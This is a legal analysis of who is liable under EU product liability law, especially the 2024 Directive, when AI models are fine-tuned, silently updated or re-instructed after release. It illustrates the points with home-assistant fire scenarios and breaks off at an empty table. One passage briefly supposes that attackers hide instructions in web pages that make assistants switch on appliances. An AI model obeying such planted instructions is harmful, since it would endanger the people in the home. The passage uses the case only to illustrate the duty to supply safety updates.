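# Who is liable when an AI model is fine-tuned or updated after release

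## How AI models change after release, and how product liability works

Product liability law determines when the maker or seller of a product must compensate someone the product has injured. Courts and lawmakers developed it for physical goods, which change little after they leave the factory except through wear and misuse. Companies, however, retrain AI models, replace them and rewrite their instructions for as long as people use them, and the company that makes a change often neither built the model nor has its name on the finished product. When such a change leads to an injury, lawyers disagree about whether the original developer, the company that made the change, or every company in the supply chain should pay. Some doubt that rules written for goods suit AI models at all.

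A 1985 directive governs claims over defective products in the European Union. A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own national law. The 1985 directive's replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), or "the Directive", applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

### Foundation models and the products built on them

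A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, such as web pages, books and computer code, and used as the base for many products. It consists of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. A computer turns a piece of text into numbers, combines these with the weights and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Repeating this step produces a sentence. During training, the computer compares the model's predictions with the text that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over an enormous quantity of text. Further training on examples of good answers gets the model to follow instructions. Developers do not write rules such as "never heat an empty room" into the weights, and they cannot tell from reading the weights whether the model would follow such a rule, so they rely mostly on testing.

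The provider is the company that trains and supplies the foundation model, and the app maker is a company that builds a product on the model and sells that product under its own name. In a home assistant, for example, the app maker writes ordinary software that sends the model the user's words, a list of the appliances in the house and some standing instructions. The model returns text, which may be a command ("heater, on, 22 degrees") that the software carries out. What the heater does therefore depends on both the model's weights and the app maker's instructions and code.

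Providers supply models in two ways. They can publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, for download, but they can't recall or alter the copies afterwards. They can also host a model on their own computers and let users access it over the internet, so they can change it at any time.

### How behaviour changes after release

The most direct way to change a finished model is to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of data, perhaps a few thousand requests paired with the answers a company wants. Anyone who has downloaded open weights can do this on rented computers without the provider's help. A company that changes a model after release, by fine-tuning or other means, is a modifier.

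One common shortcut, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small set of extra numbers that the computer adds to them. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million numbers. The extra set for that block may be two thin blocks of 4,096 by 16, with about 131,000 numbers in total, or 0.8 per cent as many. The modifier then ships the provider's unchanged model plus a small file. Even a small file can have a large effect, because each weight serves many tasks at once. Training on household commands can therefore also shift how the model handles requests that the examples didn't cover, including requests where safety matters.

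Providers of hosted models also sell fine-tuning as a service. The modifier chooses and uploads the training examples, and the provider trains the new version and keeps it on its own machines. The provider may also screen the examples and can shut off the new version, so it is much more involved in the change than a provider whose model someone has downloaded.

A provider can also replace a hosted model. App makers request a model by name, and the name may point to a fixed, dated version or to whichever version the provider currently prefers. If it points to the preferred version, the home assistant's model can change from one day to the next even though the app maker has not changed its code. The new model may be better on average but worse at one particular kind of request. A change that the provider does not tell its users about is called a silent update.

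Other changes leave the weights unchanged. Providers and app makers both place standing text, called system instructions, before each user's message, and both can run filters, separate programs that block or rewrite certain requests and answers. If someone replaces "ask before switching on any heating appliance" with "avoid unnecessary questions", the assistant may start turning on heaters without asking, and a later inspection of the weights would not reveal the change.

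Withdrawing a model can also change how apps behave, though less obviously. When a provider retires a hosted version, every app maker that relied on it has to move to another, and instructions that worked well with the old version may work differently with the new one. A provider of open weights can take down the download page, but existing copies still run as before.

The user operates the finished product and usually sees none of this. The injured person may be someone other than the user, such as a guest or neighbour hurt in a fire.

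### Two running cases

In the fine-tuning case, a small company downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it and sells a home assistant that runs appliances. The assistant wrongly switches on a heater, starting a fire that causes 300,000 euros of injury and damage. The company is both the modifier and the app maker. The provider has no control over the copy of the model inside the assistant.

In the silent-update case, the same assistant uses a hosted model. The provider updates the model without notice, and the same fire follows. The app maker has changed nothing and may not know about the update.

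### Contract, negligence and strict liability

Under contract liability, a buyer can claim against the seller for failing to supply what the contract required. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2018) notes that the claimant has to show that a contract exists. In both cases the buyer of the assistant has a contract with the app maker and probably none with the provider. A guest with burns has a contract with neither, although some legal systems, including Germany's and Austria's, sometimes let people close to the buyer rely on the buyer's contract. Contracts between companies and customers also tend to limit what the customer can recover.

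Negligence is liability for carelessness, and it doesn't require a contract. The claimant must show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the harm. In the silent-update case, the claimant must find out which tests the provider ran before it changed the model and persuade a court that a careful provider would have run more. The provider holds nearly all the evidence. When the Commission proposed the 1985 rules, it expected any system other than liability without fault either to create "almost insurmountable difficulties of proof" for injured people or to miss the most important causes of damage.

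Under strict liability, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. The usual justification is that the maker can add the cost of compensation to the price of the product, which spreads the loss over all buyers.

The practical difference between negligence and strict liability depends on what the maker could have known. *The Millennium Bug and Product Liability* (Howells, 1999) divides the history of a risk into five stages: nobody knows of it, someone discovers it, the discovery circulates but only a minority of experts believe it, most experts believe it, and it is common knowledge in the field. Howells argues that negligence applies only at the fifth stage, because a company that did what its competitors did has usually behaved reasonably, whereas the 1985 rules certainly apply at the third. Suppose a few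 researchers had published tests in which fine-tuned models mistook questions about heaters for orders to switch them on, and the industry had ignored the results. The small company in the fine-tuning case could answer a negligence claim by pointing to industry practice, but that answer would carry little weight against a strict liability claim.

The difference is smaller than the labels suggest. Howells also thought that the 1985 rules leave room for acceptable risks, and the rules include a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Under Europe's strict liability, a maker can be liable even if it was careful, but the law is fairly tolerant about what counts as a defect.

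### The 1985 Directive and the day of sale

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) made strict product liability a common European rule. It holds the "producer" liable for damage caused by a defect in the product. The term covers the manufacturer of the finished product, the manufacturer of a component and any company that presents itself as the producer by putting its name on the goods. If two of them are liable, the injured person can claim the full sum from either, and no contract term can remove that right. The directive covers death, personal injury and, above a threshold of 500 euros, damage to private property.

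Under the 1985 text, a product has a defect if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The test concerns safety, not how well the product works. A home assistant that plays the wrong song is not defective in this sense, but one that turns on a heater nobody asked for may be. The public's expectations count, not one buyer's unusual ones. Howells called the definition circular and described two ways of reading it. On the reading that favours claimants, people may expect a product to carry only the risks that its use makes unavoidable. Producers prefer to add that people can expect only reasonable behaviour from a manufacturer, taking into account the cost of removing the risk. Makers of computers that stored years as two digits could argue, for example, that memory was expensive and that customers would not have wanted to pay for four.

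When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider all the circumstances, including, under the 1985 text, when the producer put the product into circulation. A product does not become defective merely because a better one appears later. The defence for undiscoverable defects also depends on the state of knowledge on the date of circulation, and the injured person's rights expire ten years after that date.

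If courts judge a product by its safety on the day it entered circulation, the producer is not responsible for a fault that developed afterwards. To use this later-defect defence under Article 7, the producer must prove that the defect probably did not exist at that time or came into being later. The defence exists because the manufacturer normally loses control of a product when it is sold, according to the preamble to the new law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024).

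This makes sense for a kettle. If the insulation was cracked when the kettle left the factory, the manufacturer pays. If a repairer rewired it badly three years later, the manufacturer could not have known or intervened, and holding it liable would make it pay for someone else's mistake.

Product liability rules are harder to apply to software. If an AI model counts as a product, the small company in the fine-tuning case cannot argue that the defect arose later, because the assistant already had it when the company sold it under its own name. The provider of the original model can argue that fine-tuning introduced the defect after it supplied the model. A component maker also has a defence if the defect lies in the design of the larger product. Both arguments are considerably weaker if the original model would have made the same mistake.

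The silent-update case is worse for the injured person because, on a literal reading, both companies can use the later-defect defence. The app maker sold an assistant that worked, the provider first supplied a model that worked, and the update introduced the defect. A claimant could argue that the assistant was defective from the start because it let a remote, changeable model switch on heaters without any check, which would make the app maker liable. Alternatively, the claimant could argue that each new version is a separate product, which the provider put into circulation on the day of the update. The 1985 Directive does not settle which reading is correct, and the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the revision of the Product Liability Directive* (2022) acknowledged that the rules were unclear about liability for defective updates. Under the new Directive, manufacturers cannot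 use this defence when the defect comes from a software update within their control.

### Whether software was a product at all

The claim that each update is a new product holds only if software is a product, and scholars disagreed about whether it was for most of the history of the 1985 rules. The rules define "product" as "all movables" and add that electricity is included. Lawyers commonly took "movables" to mean tangible things, since hardly any intangible goods were on general sale in 1985, as the European Commission observed in its evaluation. The mention of electricity supports both sides, because it shows that something intangible can be a product but also suggests that intangible things must be expressly mentioned, and the rules did not mention software.

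Some writers thought software was similar enough to a movable item to count as a product under the 1985 rules, because buyers treat a program much as they treat any other purchase. Others compared it to a service, which those rules do not cover. The answer could depend on how the software reached the customer. The Commission thought the rules could cover a program already inside an appliance at the time of sale, since the manufacturer is liable for the whole appliance. Software that the owner installed later was harder to classify, and a hosted model is harder still, because the customer never receives a copy. Even outside AI, member states disagreed about products sold together with services. Finland and Luxembourg treated the service as part of the product, while Italy and the Netherlands, among others, did not.

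Member states filled this gap unevenly. According to the evaluation, 18 of the then 28 had no rules outside contract law that specifically protected consumers against defects in services or in intangible things such as software. Nine had such rules, and two of these, Greece and Lithuania, did this by extending the provisions of the 1985 Directive. In *Product Liability*, a policy brief for the German think tank cep, Harta and Mazzone welcomed the Commission's 2022 proposal to name software as a product, saying it would bring legal certainty.

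There is little evidence that this doubt left many injured people without compensation. In the Commission's public consultation, 58 per cent of consumers and 45 per cent of producers thought that the rules were or might become uncertain for some products, such as those that run on self-learning algorithms, but only 113 people and organisations replied. The evaluation found few incidents in which the 1985 rules had failed to apply. But it covered 2000 to 2016, before companies began selling products built on foundation models, so the small number of cases is weak evidence about assistants that run heaters. The new Directive lists software among products, but an assistant that went on the market before the changeover stays under the 1985 rules, and a court hearing a claim over it may still have to decide whether its software was a product.

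## What the EU directive covers from December 2026

Article 4(1) of the Directive ends the dispute over whether software is a product by listing it as one, along with raw materials and the design files that machines such as 3D printers follow. Recital 13 explains that software, including AI systems, is a product whether it is supplied on a device, through the cloud or by subscription. Recitals are numbered explanations in the preamble that guide courts in reading the articles but create no rules of their own.

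Articles 1 to 3 define the Directive's scope. Only individuals can claim, not companies, although an insurer that has paid the injured person can take over the claim. The Directive excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and it does not affect contract and negligence claims under national law. On matters the Directive covers, no member state may give injured people more or less protection unless an article expressly allows it. Article 18, for instance, lets a state remove the defence for undiscoverable defects in particular categories of product.

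### Apps, hosted models and bare weights

The home assistant in both running cases is a product, and the company that sells it under its own name is its manufacturer. This would still be true if the company gave the assistant away in the course of business. A company can even be liable without supplying its software to anyone, because Article 4(10) also counts as a manufacturer anyone who develops a product for their own use. A hotel that built an assistant to run the heating in its own rooms could therefore be liable to a guest with burns. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide for small Austrian businesses, says that using software internally does not make a firm a manufacturer. That is right for a tax adviser who drafts letters with a bought chatbot, but too broad as a general rule.

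A hosted model is harder to classify, because the provider could call it a service. The Directive generally excludes services but covers a "related service", which Article 4(3) defines as a digital service so closely tied to a product that the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Recital 17's examples include a service that regulates a smart fridge's temperature and a voice assistant that lets people control products by speaking. The hosted model in the silent-update case is similar, since the assistant cannot interpret a request without it. It also fits recital 13, which covers software that customers access through a network.

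Article 4(4) defines a component as any item, tangible or intangible, that is part of a product or connected to it, and the definition includes related services. The hosted model is therefore a component of the assistant whether it is classed as an item or a related service, and its provider can be liable to the victim of that fire for a defect in the model.

Whether a hosted model is a product or a service matters when there is no app maker, for example when a homeowner writes a short program that connects the model to the heater. Under recital 36, if someone adds a component without the involvement of the product's manufacturer, the injured person can claim against the component's maker only if the component is itself a product. The model's provider would therefore have a reason to insist that it sells a service. Recital 13 makes that hard to defend, because a subscription to a hosted model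 looks much like any other software subscription.

A provider might argue instead that it sells information, which is not a product under recital 13. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of the 1985 rules in its 2021 *Krone* judgment. An Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous home remedy seems similar, since its advice is also information, but a program generated that advice and the fault is in the program. The comparison does not fit a model that switches on a heater, because the model's output is a command that other software carries out. No court can have decided how to treat chatbot advice under the Directive,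 which does not cover products that went on the market before 9 December 2026.

The same recital leaves some doubt about whether the directive covers open weights. It excludes information such as "the mere source code of software", the text that programmers write and that another program usually translates before a computer can run it. Neither the recitals nor the articles mention model weights. Weights are closer to a finished program than to source code, because the computer calculates with them directly and people cannot read them. The recital's reason for covering software, that it can cause damage "through its execution", also applies to weights. A provider could still argue that its weights resemble source code because they are a file of numbers, published for others to study and adapt, that does nothing until someone else's program loads it, though a finished program also does nothing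 until an operating system starts it.

A company that publishes only weights could also argue, though weakly, that it is not a manufacturer because it does not provide an AI system. Under Recital 13, manufacturers include providers of AI systems within the meaning of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI. Under that act's preamble, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. But the recital mentions AI systems only as one example and treats every "developer or producer of software" as a manufacturer. Courts will probably treat weights as software, though one that read "information" broadly could decide otherwise. National law may not help courts much. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), includes software in its definition of a product, but the definition mentions neither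 source code nor weights.

A ruling that weights are not a product would mainly weaken the claims of people injured after they, or a friend, had downloaded the weights and connected them to a heater at home. Weights that an app maker has built into an assistant would still be a component, because they are an intangible item inside a product, and the app maker is liable for the whole assistant in any case.

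### Which harms count

Article 6 covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive removes the old 500-euro threshold for property damage.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Burns, hospital bills and lost wages | Yes | Personal injury, and the material losses that follow from it |
| A trauma disorder | Yes, with a medical diagnosis | Psychological harm counts if it is medically recognised |
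| Pain and suffering | Depends on the country | National law decides whether such losses earn compensation |
| House and furniture | Yes | Private property |
| A laptop for both work and private use | Yes | Only property with an exclusively professional use is out |
| Stock for a business that the resident runs from home | No | Exclusively professional use |
| The assistant itself | No | The defective product; the buyer can look to the sales contract |
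| The heater | Usually | Excluded if its own maker built in the assistant or agreed to the connection |
| Family photographs on a damaged disk | Yes, for the cost of recovery | No loss if the owner has a free backup |
| Client files on the same disk | No | For data, any professional use is enough to exclude them |

If the fire spread to a company's shop next door, the company would have no claim under the Directive and would have to rely on national negligence law.

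The directive also does not cover pure economic loss, which is money someone loses without any injury or damage to property. If the assistant had run the heater all winter without starting a fire, the resident could not recover the electricity bill. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade article, makes the same point about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money. The article gives the example of JPMorgan, an American bank that leaves losses from an AI agent with the customer.

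Under Recital 24, privacy breaches and discrimination, like pure economic loss, do not "by themselves" give rise to liability. If a letting agency's model rejects a tenant because of a foreign surname, the tenant has to use equality or data protection law, both of which the Directive leaves intact. If the rejection caused a medically recognised illness, the tenant could in principle claim for the illness, but would still have to show that the model lacked the safety that people may expect, and a court might doubt whether fair treatment is a matter of safety.

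These limits exclude much of what goes wrong with language models in ordinary use, such as false statements, bad purchases and leaked secrets. The Directive matters most where a model controls something physical or gives advice that someone's health depends on, though the exclusion of information may hinder claims over advice.

### When a model counts as defective

Article 7 keeps the existing test, under which a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. It adds that a product is also defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires, so a claimant who can show that a product breaks a safety rule does not need to argue about what the public expects.

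For everything else, courts weigh a longer list of circumstances than before. For a home assistant, they must consider how other products are likely to affect it, and recital 32 gives smart homes as an example. They must also consider foreseeable use, including ordinary carelessness and the way children behave. A child who tells the assistant to "make it really hot" is a foreseeable user. A warning that the assistant "may occasionally operate appliances without a request" would not protect the manufacturer, because listing every conceivable side effect does not make an unsafe product safe, according to recital 31.

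Article 7(2)(c), which is new, requires courts to take account of a product's ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after it goes on the market. Recital 32 explains that people may legitimately expect manufacturers to design software that does not develop hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour therefore remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, and cannot blame the customer for what the product learned in the customer's home.

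Most foundation models do not learn in the strict sense while people use them, because their weights stay fixed between versions. Products built on them can still change with use. For example, a home assistant may store the note "the family likes the bedroom warm", send it to the model with every later request and start heating an empty bedroom, even though the model has not changed since the sale. Article 7(2)(c) refers to the *product's* ability to learn, so it should cover this case, and proving that the weights had not changed would do little to help a manufacturer.

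Courts will still judge a product's safety as of the day it went on the market, but if the manufacturer keeps control of it afterwards, under the directive they will use the day that control ends. For a hosted model, that may be the day the provider withdraws it.

Under recital 30, a court may find a product defective without examining the item itself if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The rule makes sense for pacemakers, where testing the item may mean surgery. It could also matter for software, because every download of one version of a model contains the same weights, which makes the copies more alike than any two pacemakers. After one household has proved that a version of the assistant mistakes questions about the heater for orders, a neighbour with the same version has a good argument that theirs is defective too. The manufacturer would reply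 that instructions, stored notes and connected appliances differ from house to house, and that the same weights can be safe in one product and dangerous in another.

Article 7(3) keeps the rule that a product is not defective solely because a better one exists, and extends it to updates. Without that rule, improving a piece of software could be enough to prove its earlier versions defective. Suppose the small company in the fine-tuning case releases a second version that asks before it turns on a heater. The family whose house burned down under the first version cannot win solely by pointing to the second, but they can use it alongside other evidence. If it shows that a check was cheap and easy to add, it supports the argument that people could have expected one from the start.

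Article 7(3) also applies when the better product has "already been" on the market. In the silent-update case, the older version was safer, and the provider can argue that this alone does not make the replacement defective. The victim has to show that the new version falls below the safety the public may expect. That should not be difficult when the fault is a heater that comes on by itself. It would be harder if the update had made the assistant only slightly worse at a rare kind of request and better at everything else.

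### Disclaimers, caps and time limits

Article 15 keeps the ban on contract terms that limit or exclude liability to the injured person, and extends it to limits in national law. Under open-weight licences, providers often supply the model as is and accept no liability, and the terms of hosted models often cap damages at a modest sum. These clauses have no effect against an injured person who claims under the Directive. National law determines their effect in claims outside the Directive, including claims for pure economic loss, and companies can still use them to divide the cost among themselves.

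The ban on national limits changes German law in particular. The 1985 rules let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, and Germany set its cap at 85 million euros. If a defective product injured 400 people and each lost 250,000 euros, their losses would total 100 million euros, 15 million more than the cap. Bitkom (2025), Germany's digital industry association, accepted that Article 15 leaves member states no choice but called the approach questionable, because the cap had compensated companies for being liable without fault. The objection has some merit for foundation models, since one faulty version can reach many homes at once and the provider's possible loss has no upper limit. But that reach is also a reason against a cap, because once losses exceed it, each victim receives less as the number of injured people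 grows.

One of the directive's two time limits, in Article 16, gives the injured person three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the company that can be liable. In the silent-update case, the family knows the app maker's name from the box but may learn much later which provider's model the assistant used. On a natural reading of the article, the three years for a claim against the provider start only then.

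Article 17 keeps the old rule that a claimant must begin proceedings within ten years of the product going on the market, whether or not anyone knew of the defect. For injuries that are slow to appear, such as lung disease from toxic smoke, the limit is 25 years. A substantial modification, meaning a change so large that the law treats the result as a new product, starts a new ten-year period, but an ordinary update does not (recital 58). If an app maker put an assistant on the market on 1 March 2027, the right to claim against the app maker would end on 1 March 2037. A family hurt in a fire in 2038 could not claim, even if an ordinary update from 2036 had caused the fire.

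### The starting date and the national laws

The Directive dates from 23 October 2024. Article 22 requires member states to have their own laws in force by 9 December 2026. Article 21 ends the 1985 rules on the same day, except for products that went on the market before it. Article 2 originally applied the new rules to products that went on the market after 9 December 2026, so neither set of rules would have covered an assistant launched on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date on 7 May 2026, and the new rules now cover products placed on the market, or first used in business without a sale, after 8 December 2026.

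The Blue Guide, the European Commission's guidance on product rules, applies "placing on the market" to each individual item, so a kettle that leaves the factory in 2027 comes under the new rules even if its design is ten years old. Software is harder to divide into individual items. If every download counts as one, an assistant first offered in 2025 falls under the Directive for customers who download it from 9 December 2026 onwards. If the release of a version is what counts, those customers stay under the 1985 rules, at least until the maker changes the assistant substantially. Providers of hosted models have a stronger case for the second reading, because there are no copies to count. The Directive does not settle the question, which will affect many claims in the first few years because most software in use in early 2027 will be older than the Directive's starting date.

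An EU directive applies to companies through national law, and member states are not equally ready. The German government sent its bill, Bundestag paper 21/4297, to parliament on 25 February 2026. Januschewsky reports that the Bundestag passed the law on 8 October and that it appeared in the federal law gazette on 27 October. It replaces the German act of 1989 entirely. In the bill, the government estimated that the new rules on disclosing evidence would cost courts about 35,000 euros a year and companies about 26,000 euros, which implies few additional disputes. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, an article on a German technology news site, Nicolas (2026) expects the practical effect on faulty apps and updates to become clear only with the first judgments.

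Austria will almost certainly miss the December 2026 deadline. The justice ministry's draft of a new product liability act (151/ME) reached parliament on 23 October 2026, and the consultation closed on 12 November. On 4 December, Januschewsky found neither a government bill nor a vote on parliament's website. The guide advises people who sell software in Austria to act as if the new law already applied.

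Someone injured in Vienna in January 2027 by an assistant launched that month could not simply sue under the Directive, because the Court of Justice has long held that a directive binds member states and does not by itself impose duties on private companies. In *Faccini Dori* (1994), an EU directive gave an Italian woman the right to cancel an English correspondence course, but Italy had not yet put the directive into national law, and the court held that she could not rely on it against the company. Suing in Germany would not normally help the Viennese victim either. Under the EU's Rome II regulation, a German court would usually apply the law of the country where the victim lives, provided that the product was on sale there.

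The old Austrian act would therefore still apply, but Austrian courts would have to interpret it in line with the new Directive as far as its wording allows, as the Court of Justice held in *Marleasing* (1990). This could help a good deal with an open term such as "defect", which a court can read in light of the new Article 7. It helps much less where the national wording is clear, because a court cannot read software into a statute that covers only tangible things, or ignore a defence that the statute plainly grants. Claimants can also still sue in contract and negligence, with the usual difficulties of proof.

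If these routes fail, the victim can claim against the state. In *Francovich* (1991), a case about Italian workers whose insolvent employers owed them wages, the Court of Justice held that a member state must compensate people for losses caused by its failure to implement a directive. *Dillenkofer* (1996) added that taking no measures by the deadline is a serious enough breach in itself. Suppose a silent update causes a victim to lose 300,000 euros, the insolvent app maker pays 50,000, and the old act gives no claim against the provider. If the victim can show that the Directive would have given one, and that the provider could have paid, Austria would owe the remaining 250,000 euros. Parliament could avoid such claims by backdating a late law to 9 December, the starting date in the ministry's draft.

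## The view that a provider answers for every change it can still make

Under the new Directive, companies that can still change their products can no longer use the later-defect defence. The defence protects manufacturers that lose control of a product when they sell it, and legislators saw no reason to extend it to those that keep control.

The rule met little resistance in the European Parliament, which adopted the Directive in March 2024 by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions, according to Parltrack's tracking page for the law, *2022/0302(COD) Liability for defective products*.

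### Why control should decide who pays

Wagner (2024), a Berlin law professor, makes the fullest academic case for the rule in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*. He argues that liability should move whenever control over a risk moves. In a self-driving car, the manufacturer's software chooses the speed and direction that a driver would otherwise choose, so the manufacturer should bear more of the cost when those choices go wrong. The same reasoning applies to a home assistant, because the provider's training largely determines whether the model treats its owner's question about the heater as an order.

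Wagner argues mainly from incentives. A manufacturer will properly weigh the cost of each safety measure against its benefit only if it pays for the accidents. Suppose an extra week of testing before an update costs a provider 200,000 euros and would on average prevent two fires, each causing 300,000 euros of harm. A provider that must pay for the fires saves 400,000 euros by testing, while one that need not pay saves 200,000 euros by skipping the tests and leaves the affected families with 600,000 euros of losses.

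Consumer organisations had pressed for reform on similar grounds. *Product Liability 2.0* (2020), by the European consumer federation BEUC, warned that flaws in digital goods can do harm on a large scale because so many people use the same goods. *Necessary System Update* (2022), by BEUC's German member vzbv, accepted that no complex software is free of errors but pointed out that manufacturers can find and repair them after the sale. It concluded that manufacturers should stay responsible for as long as the product is in use.

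Opponents started from the same facts. *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, a study by the Brussels think tank ECIPE, called bugs an accepted part of software development, easily fixed by remote updates, and considered strict liability disproportionate. But if a remote repair is easy, the company can make it cheaply, while the person sleeping next to the heater cannot make it. ECIPE's better point was that developers often have no say in how other companies build their software into products. The control principle allows for this, since a company keeps its defence when it has no control over a change.

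It is harder to establish whether liability makes companies more careful. vzbv relied on a study of North American traffic law, which found that fatal accidents rose by up to 10 per cent where insurance schemes replaced drivers' liability. The effect might be larger for software companies, because drivers already have their own lives to protect. But regulators and bad publicity also give companies reason to be careful, and road accidents are poor evidence of how liability would affect the testing of AI models.

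### What counts as control

Article 4(5) of the Directive defines "manufacturer's control" to cover any change to the product, including new components and updates, that the manufacturer makes itself or that it authorises or consents to when someone else makes it. A manufacturer also has control if it can supply updates, directly or through another company, and under recital 19 the product stays within its control for as long as it can do so. A provider that can update its hosted model therefore still controls it, even after leaving it unchanged for two years.

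Under Recital 18, if the maker of a smart home appliance consents to another company supplying updates for it, those updates are within the maker's control. Making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid a component does not amount to consent. During the negotiations, the Council, which represents the member states, proposed a broader definition of control than the Commission had. vzbv's *Recommendations for a Consumer-Friendly Product Liability Directive (PLD)* (2023) supported the Council's definition.

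The definition is easy to apply to hosted models, including versions the provider fine-tunes as a service, because the provider makes the changes itself.

The rule is harder to apply to models with open weights. Their licences commonly allow anyone to modify the model, so a claimant could argue that the provider has authorised every fine-tuned version in advance, rather than merely failing to forbid it. The claimant could also argue that the provider is able to supply updates, because it can publish corrected weights. Neither argument fits the reason for the rule well, because the provider never sees most of the changes and cannot install its correction in a copy running inside someone else's assistant. A court that followed that reason would require consent to a particular change and a real means of delivering an update, but the wording does not compel either reading.

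### The defences that control takes away

Article 11(1)(c) keeps the later-defect defence, but Article 11(2) removes it if the defect is due to one of four things within the manufacturer's control:

- a related service;
- software, including updates and upgrades;
- a lack of updates that are necessary to keep the product safe;
- a substantial modification.

Since the list covers software in general, a provider cannot avoid liability by showing that it never changed the weights. If it rewrites a hosted model's system instructions or loosens a filter, any resulting defect is still due to software it controls. Recital 50 also mentions machine-learning algorithms, so the rule should cover a product whose behaviour changes through learning, even if nobody has issued an update.

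Missing updates matter most when the product stays the same but the dangers around it change. Suppose a hosted model is as safe as any other when it goes on sale, but a year later attackers learn to hide instructions in web pages that make assistants switch on appliances. If the provider fails to supply an available fix and a fire results, it cannot defend itself by showing that the attack was unknown at release.

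The Directive also changes the state-of-knowledge defence for undiscoverable defects. Under the 1985 rules, this defence depended on what was known on the day the product was put into circulation. Article 11(1)(e) refers to the day the product went on the market "or" the period in which it was within the manufacturer's control. A provider might read "or" as a choice and pick the earlier, more favourable date. Recital 52 weighs against this reading because it mentions only the period of control.

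Suppose a provider releases a hosted model in January 2027 with a flaw that no existing test could reveal. Researchers publish a suitable test in March 2028, and the flaw causes a fire in June. Under the 1985 rules, the provider could rely on what people knew in January 2027. Under the Directive it probably could not, because it still controlled the model when the flaw became discoverable. Courts will probably consider only what was discoverable by the day of the damage, so the provider could still use the defence if the fire had happened in February 2028. A very literal reader might count the March discovery against the provider even then, because its control continued, but that would make the defence almost worthless to anyone who hosts a model.

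The German consumer federation vzbv asked the legislators to delete the state-of-knowledge defence, noting that German drug makers already pay for side effects that nobody could have foreseen. The legislators kept the defence, and Article 11(2) does not affect it. The law-firm blog Product Law Perspective is therefore wrong that companies cannot use it for defects in software within their control. The provider of a defective update can no longer argue that the defect arose after release, but may still try to prove that it was undiscoverable.

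### The provider in the silent-update case

Suppose the provider releases its hosted model in January 2027 and the app maker starts selling the assistant in February. In June the provider changes the model without notice, and in July the assistant mistakes the question "is the heater on?" for an order and starts the fire.

The family can claim against the provider as the manufacturer of a defective component. Article 8(1)(b) requires that the component became part of the assistant within the app maker's control. That condition is met because the app maker chose the model and connected it. The component must also have made the assistant defective. The family has a good argument for this, because the assistant worked before the update and misread a simple question after it, but the family still has to prove what happened.

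Under the old rules, the provider's best defence was that the model was safe in January, but this now fails under Article 11(2). The article refers to "the manufacturer's control" and this case involves two manufacturers, but that makes no difference here because the provider manufactures the model and made the update itself. The app maker probably consented to the supply of updates by building its product on a model that it knew another company would maintain. If the app maker had paid for a fixed version and the provider had changed it anyway, the app maker's consent would be doubtful, but the provider would still have made the change.

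The provider might then blame the assistant's design, which let a language model switch on a heater without asking anyone. Under Article 11(1)(f), a component maker can still argue in its defence that the defect lies in the design of the larger product. The argument has some force, because a confirmation step would have prevented the fire. But the same design had caused no trouble from February to June, and the provider would have to explain why the trouble began with its update. A careless design may make the app maker liable too, without releasing the provider from liability.

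The state-of-knowledge defence is also weak in this case. Recital 52 refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the provider cannot rely on its own staff never having thought of heaters. Anyone who sent the updated model a few hundred ordinary household questions could have found the fault. The defence depends on whether the defect was discoverable at all, so a provider whose model serves thousands of apps cannot rely on the objection that it is unable to test every use. That objection would matter in a negligence claim, where a court asks how much testing was reasonable. The defence is more promising for a fault that appears only in a rare combination of instructions, stored notes and appliances.

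The size of the update does not change the provider's liability. If the provider calls the update minor, Article 11(2) still applies, because it covers all software updates within the manufacturer's control. If the provider calls it substantial, the changed model counts as a new product that was defective on its first day. In either case the provider owes the family the full 300,000 euros, even if it can recover a share from the app maker.

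### A model from November 2026

Whether an update is "substantial" matters to the provider mainly because, under recital 40, a product that its maker substantially modifies through an update counts as made available on the day of the modification. The new date restarts the ten-year period for claims, and it can also bring an old product under the new rules.

Suppose a provider releases a hosted model on 16 November 2026. It makes a slight update in March 2027, meant to improve how the model handles temperatures, and a substantial one in September 2027. Assume the release date decides which rules apply, a point the Directive leaves open.

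If the slight update causes a fire in April 2027, the 1985 rules apply because the model went on the market before 9 December 2026. The family must persuade the court that those rules cover software, and the provider can use the later-defect defence without the limits in Article 11(2). The family could argue that every update is a new product, but then legislators would have had no reason to single out substantial updates in recital 40. Product Law Perspective warns companies that a later "substantial modification or update" may bring older products under the Directive, but the Directive's text clearly supports this only for substantial changes.

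If the substantial update causes a fire in October 2027, the Directive applies. Article 4(8) defines placing on the market as the first time a product becomes available in the EU, and the substantially changed model, as a new product, first became available in September 2027. The Directive probably also applies if a fault from the slight update in March causes the October fire. The new product contained that fault from its first day, so the provider could not say that the fault arose later.

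The table compares this model with one that the provider first releases in January 2027.

| First release | Update that causes the fire | Rules that apply | Later-defect defence for the provider | Start of the ten-year period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
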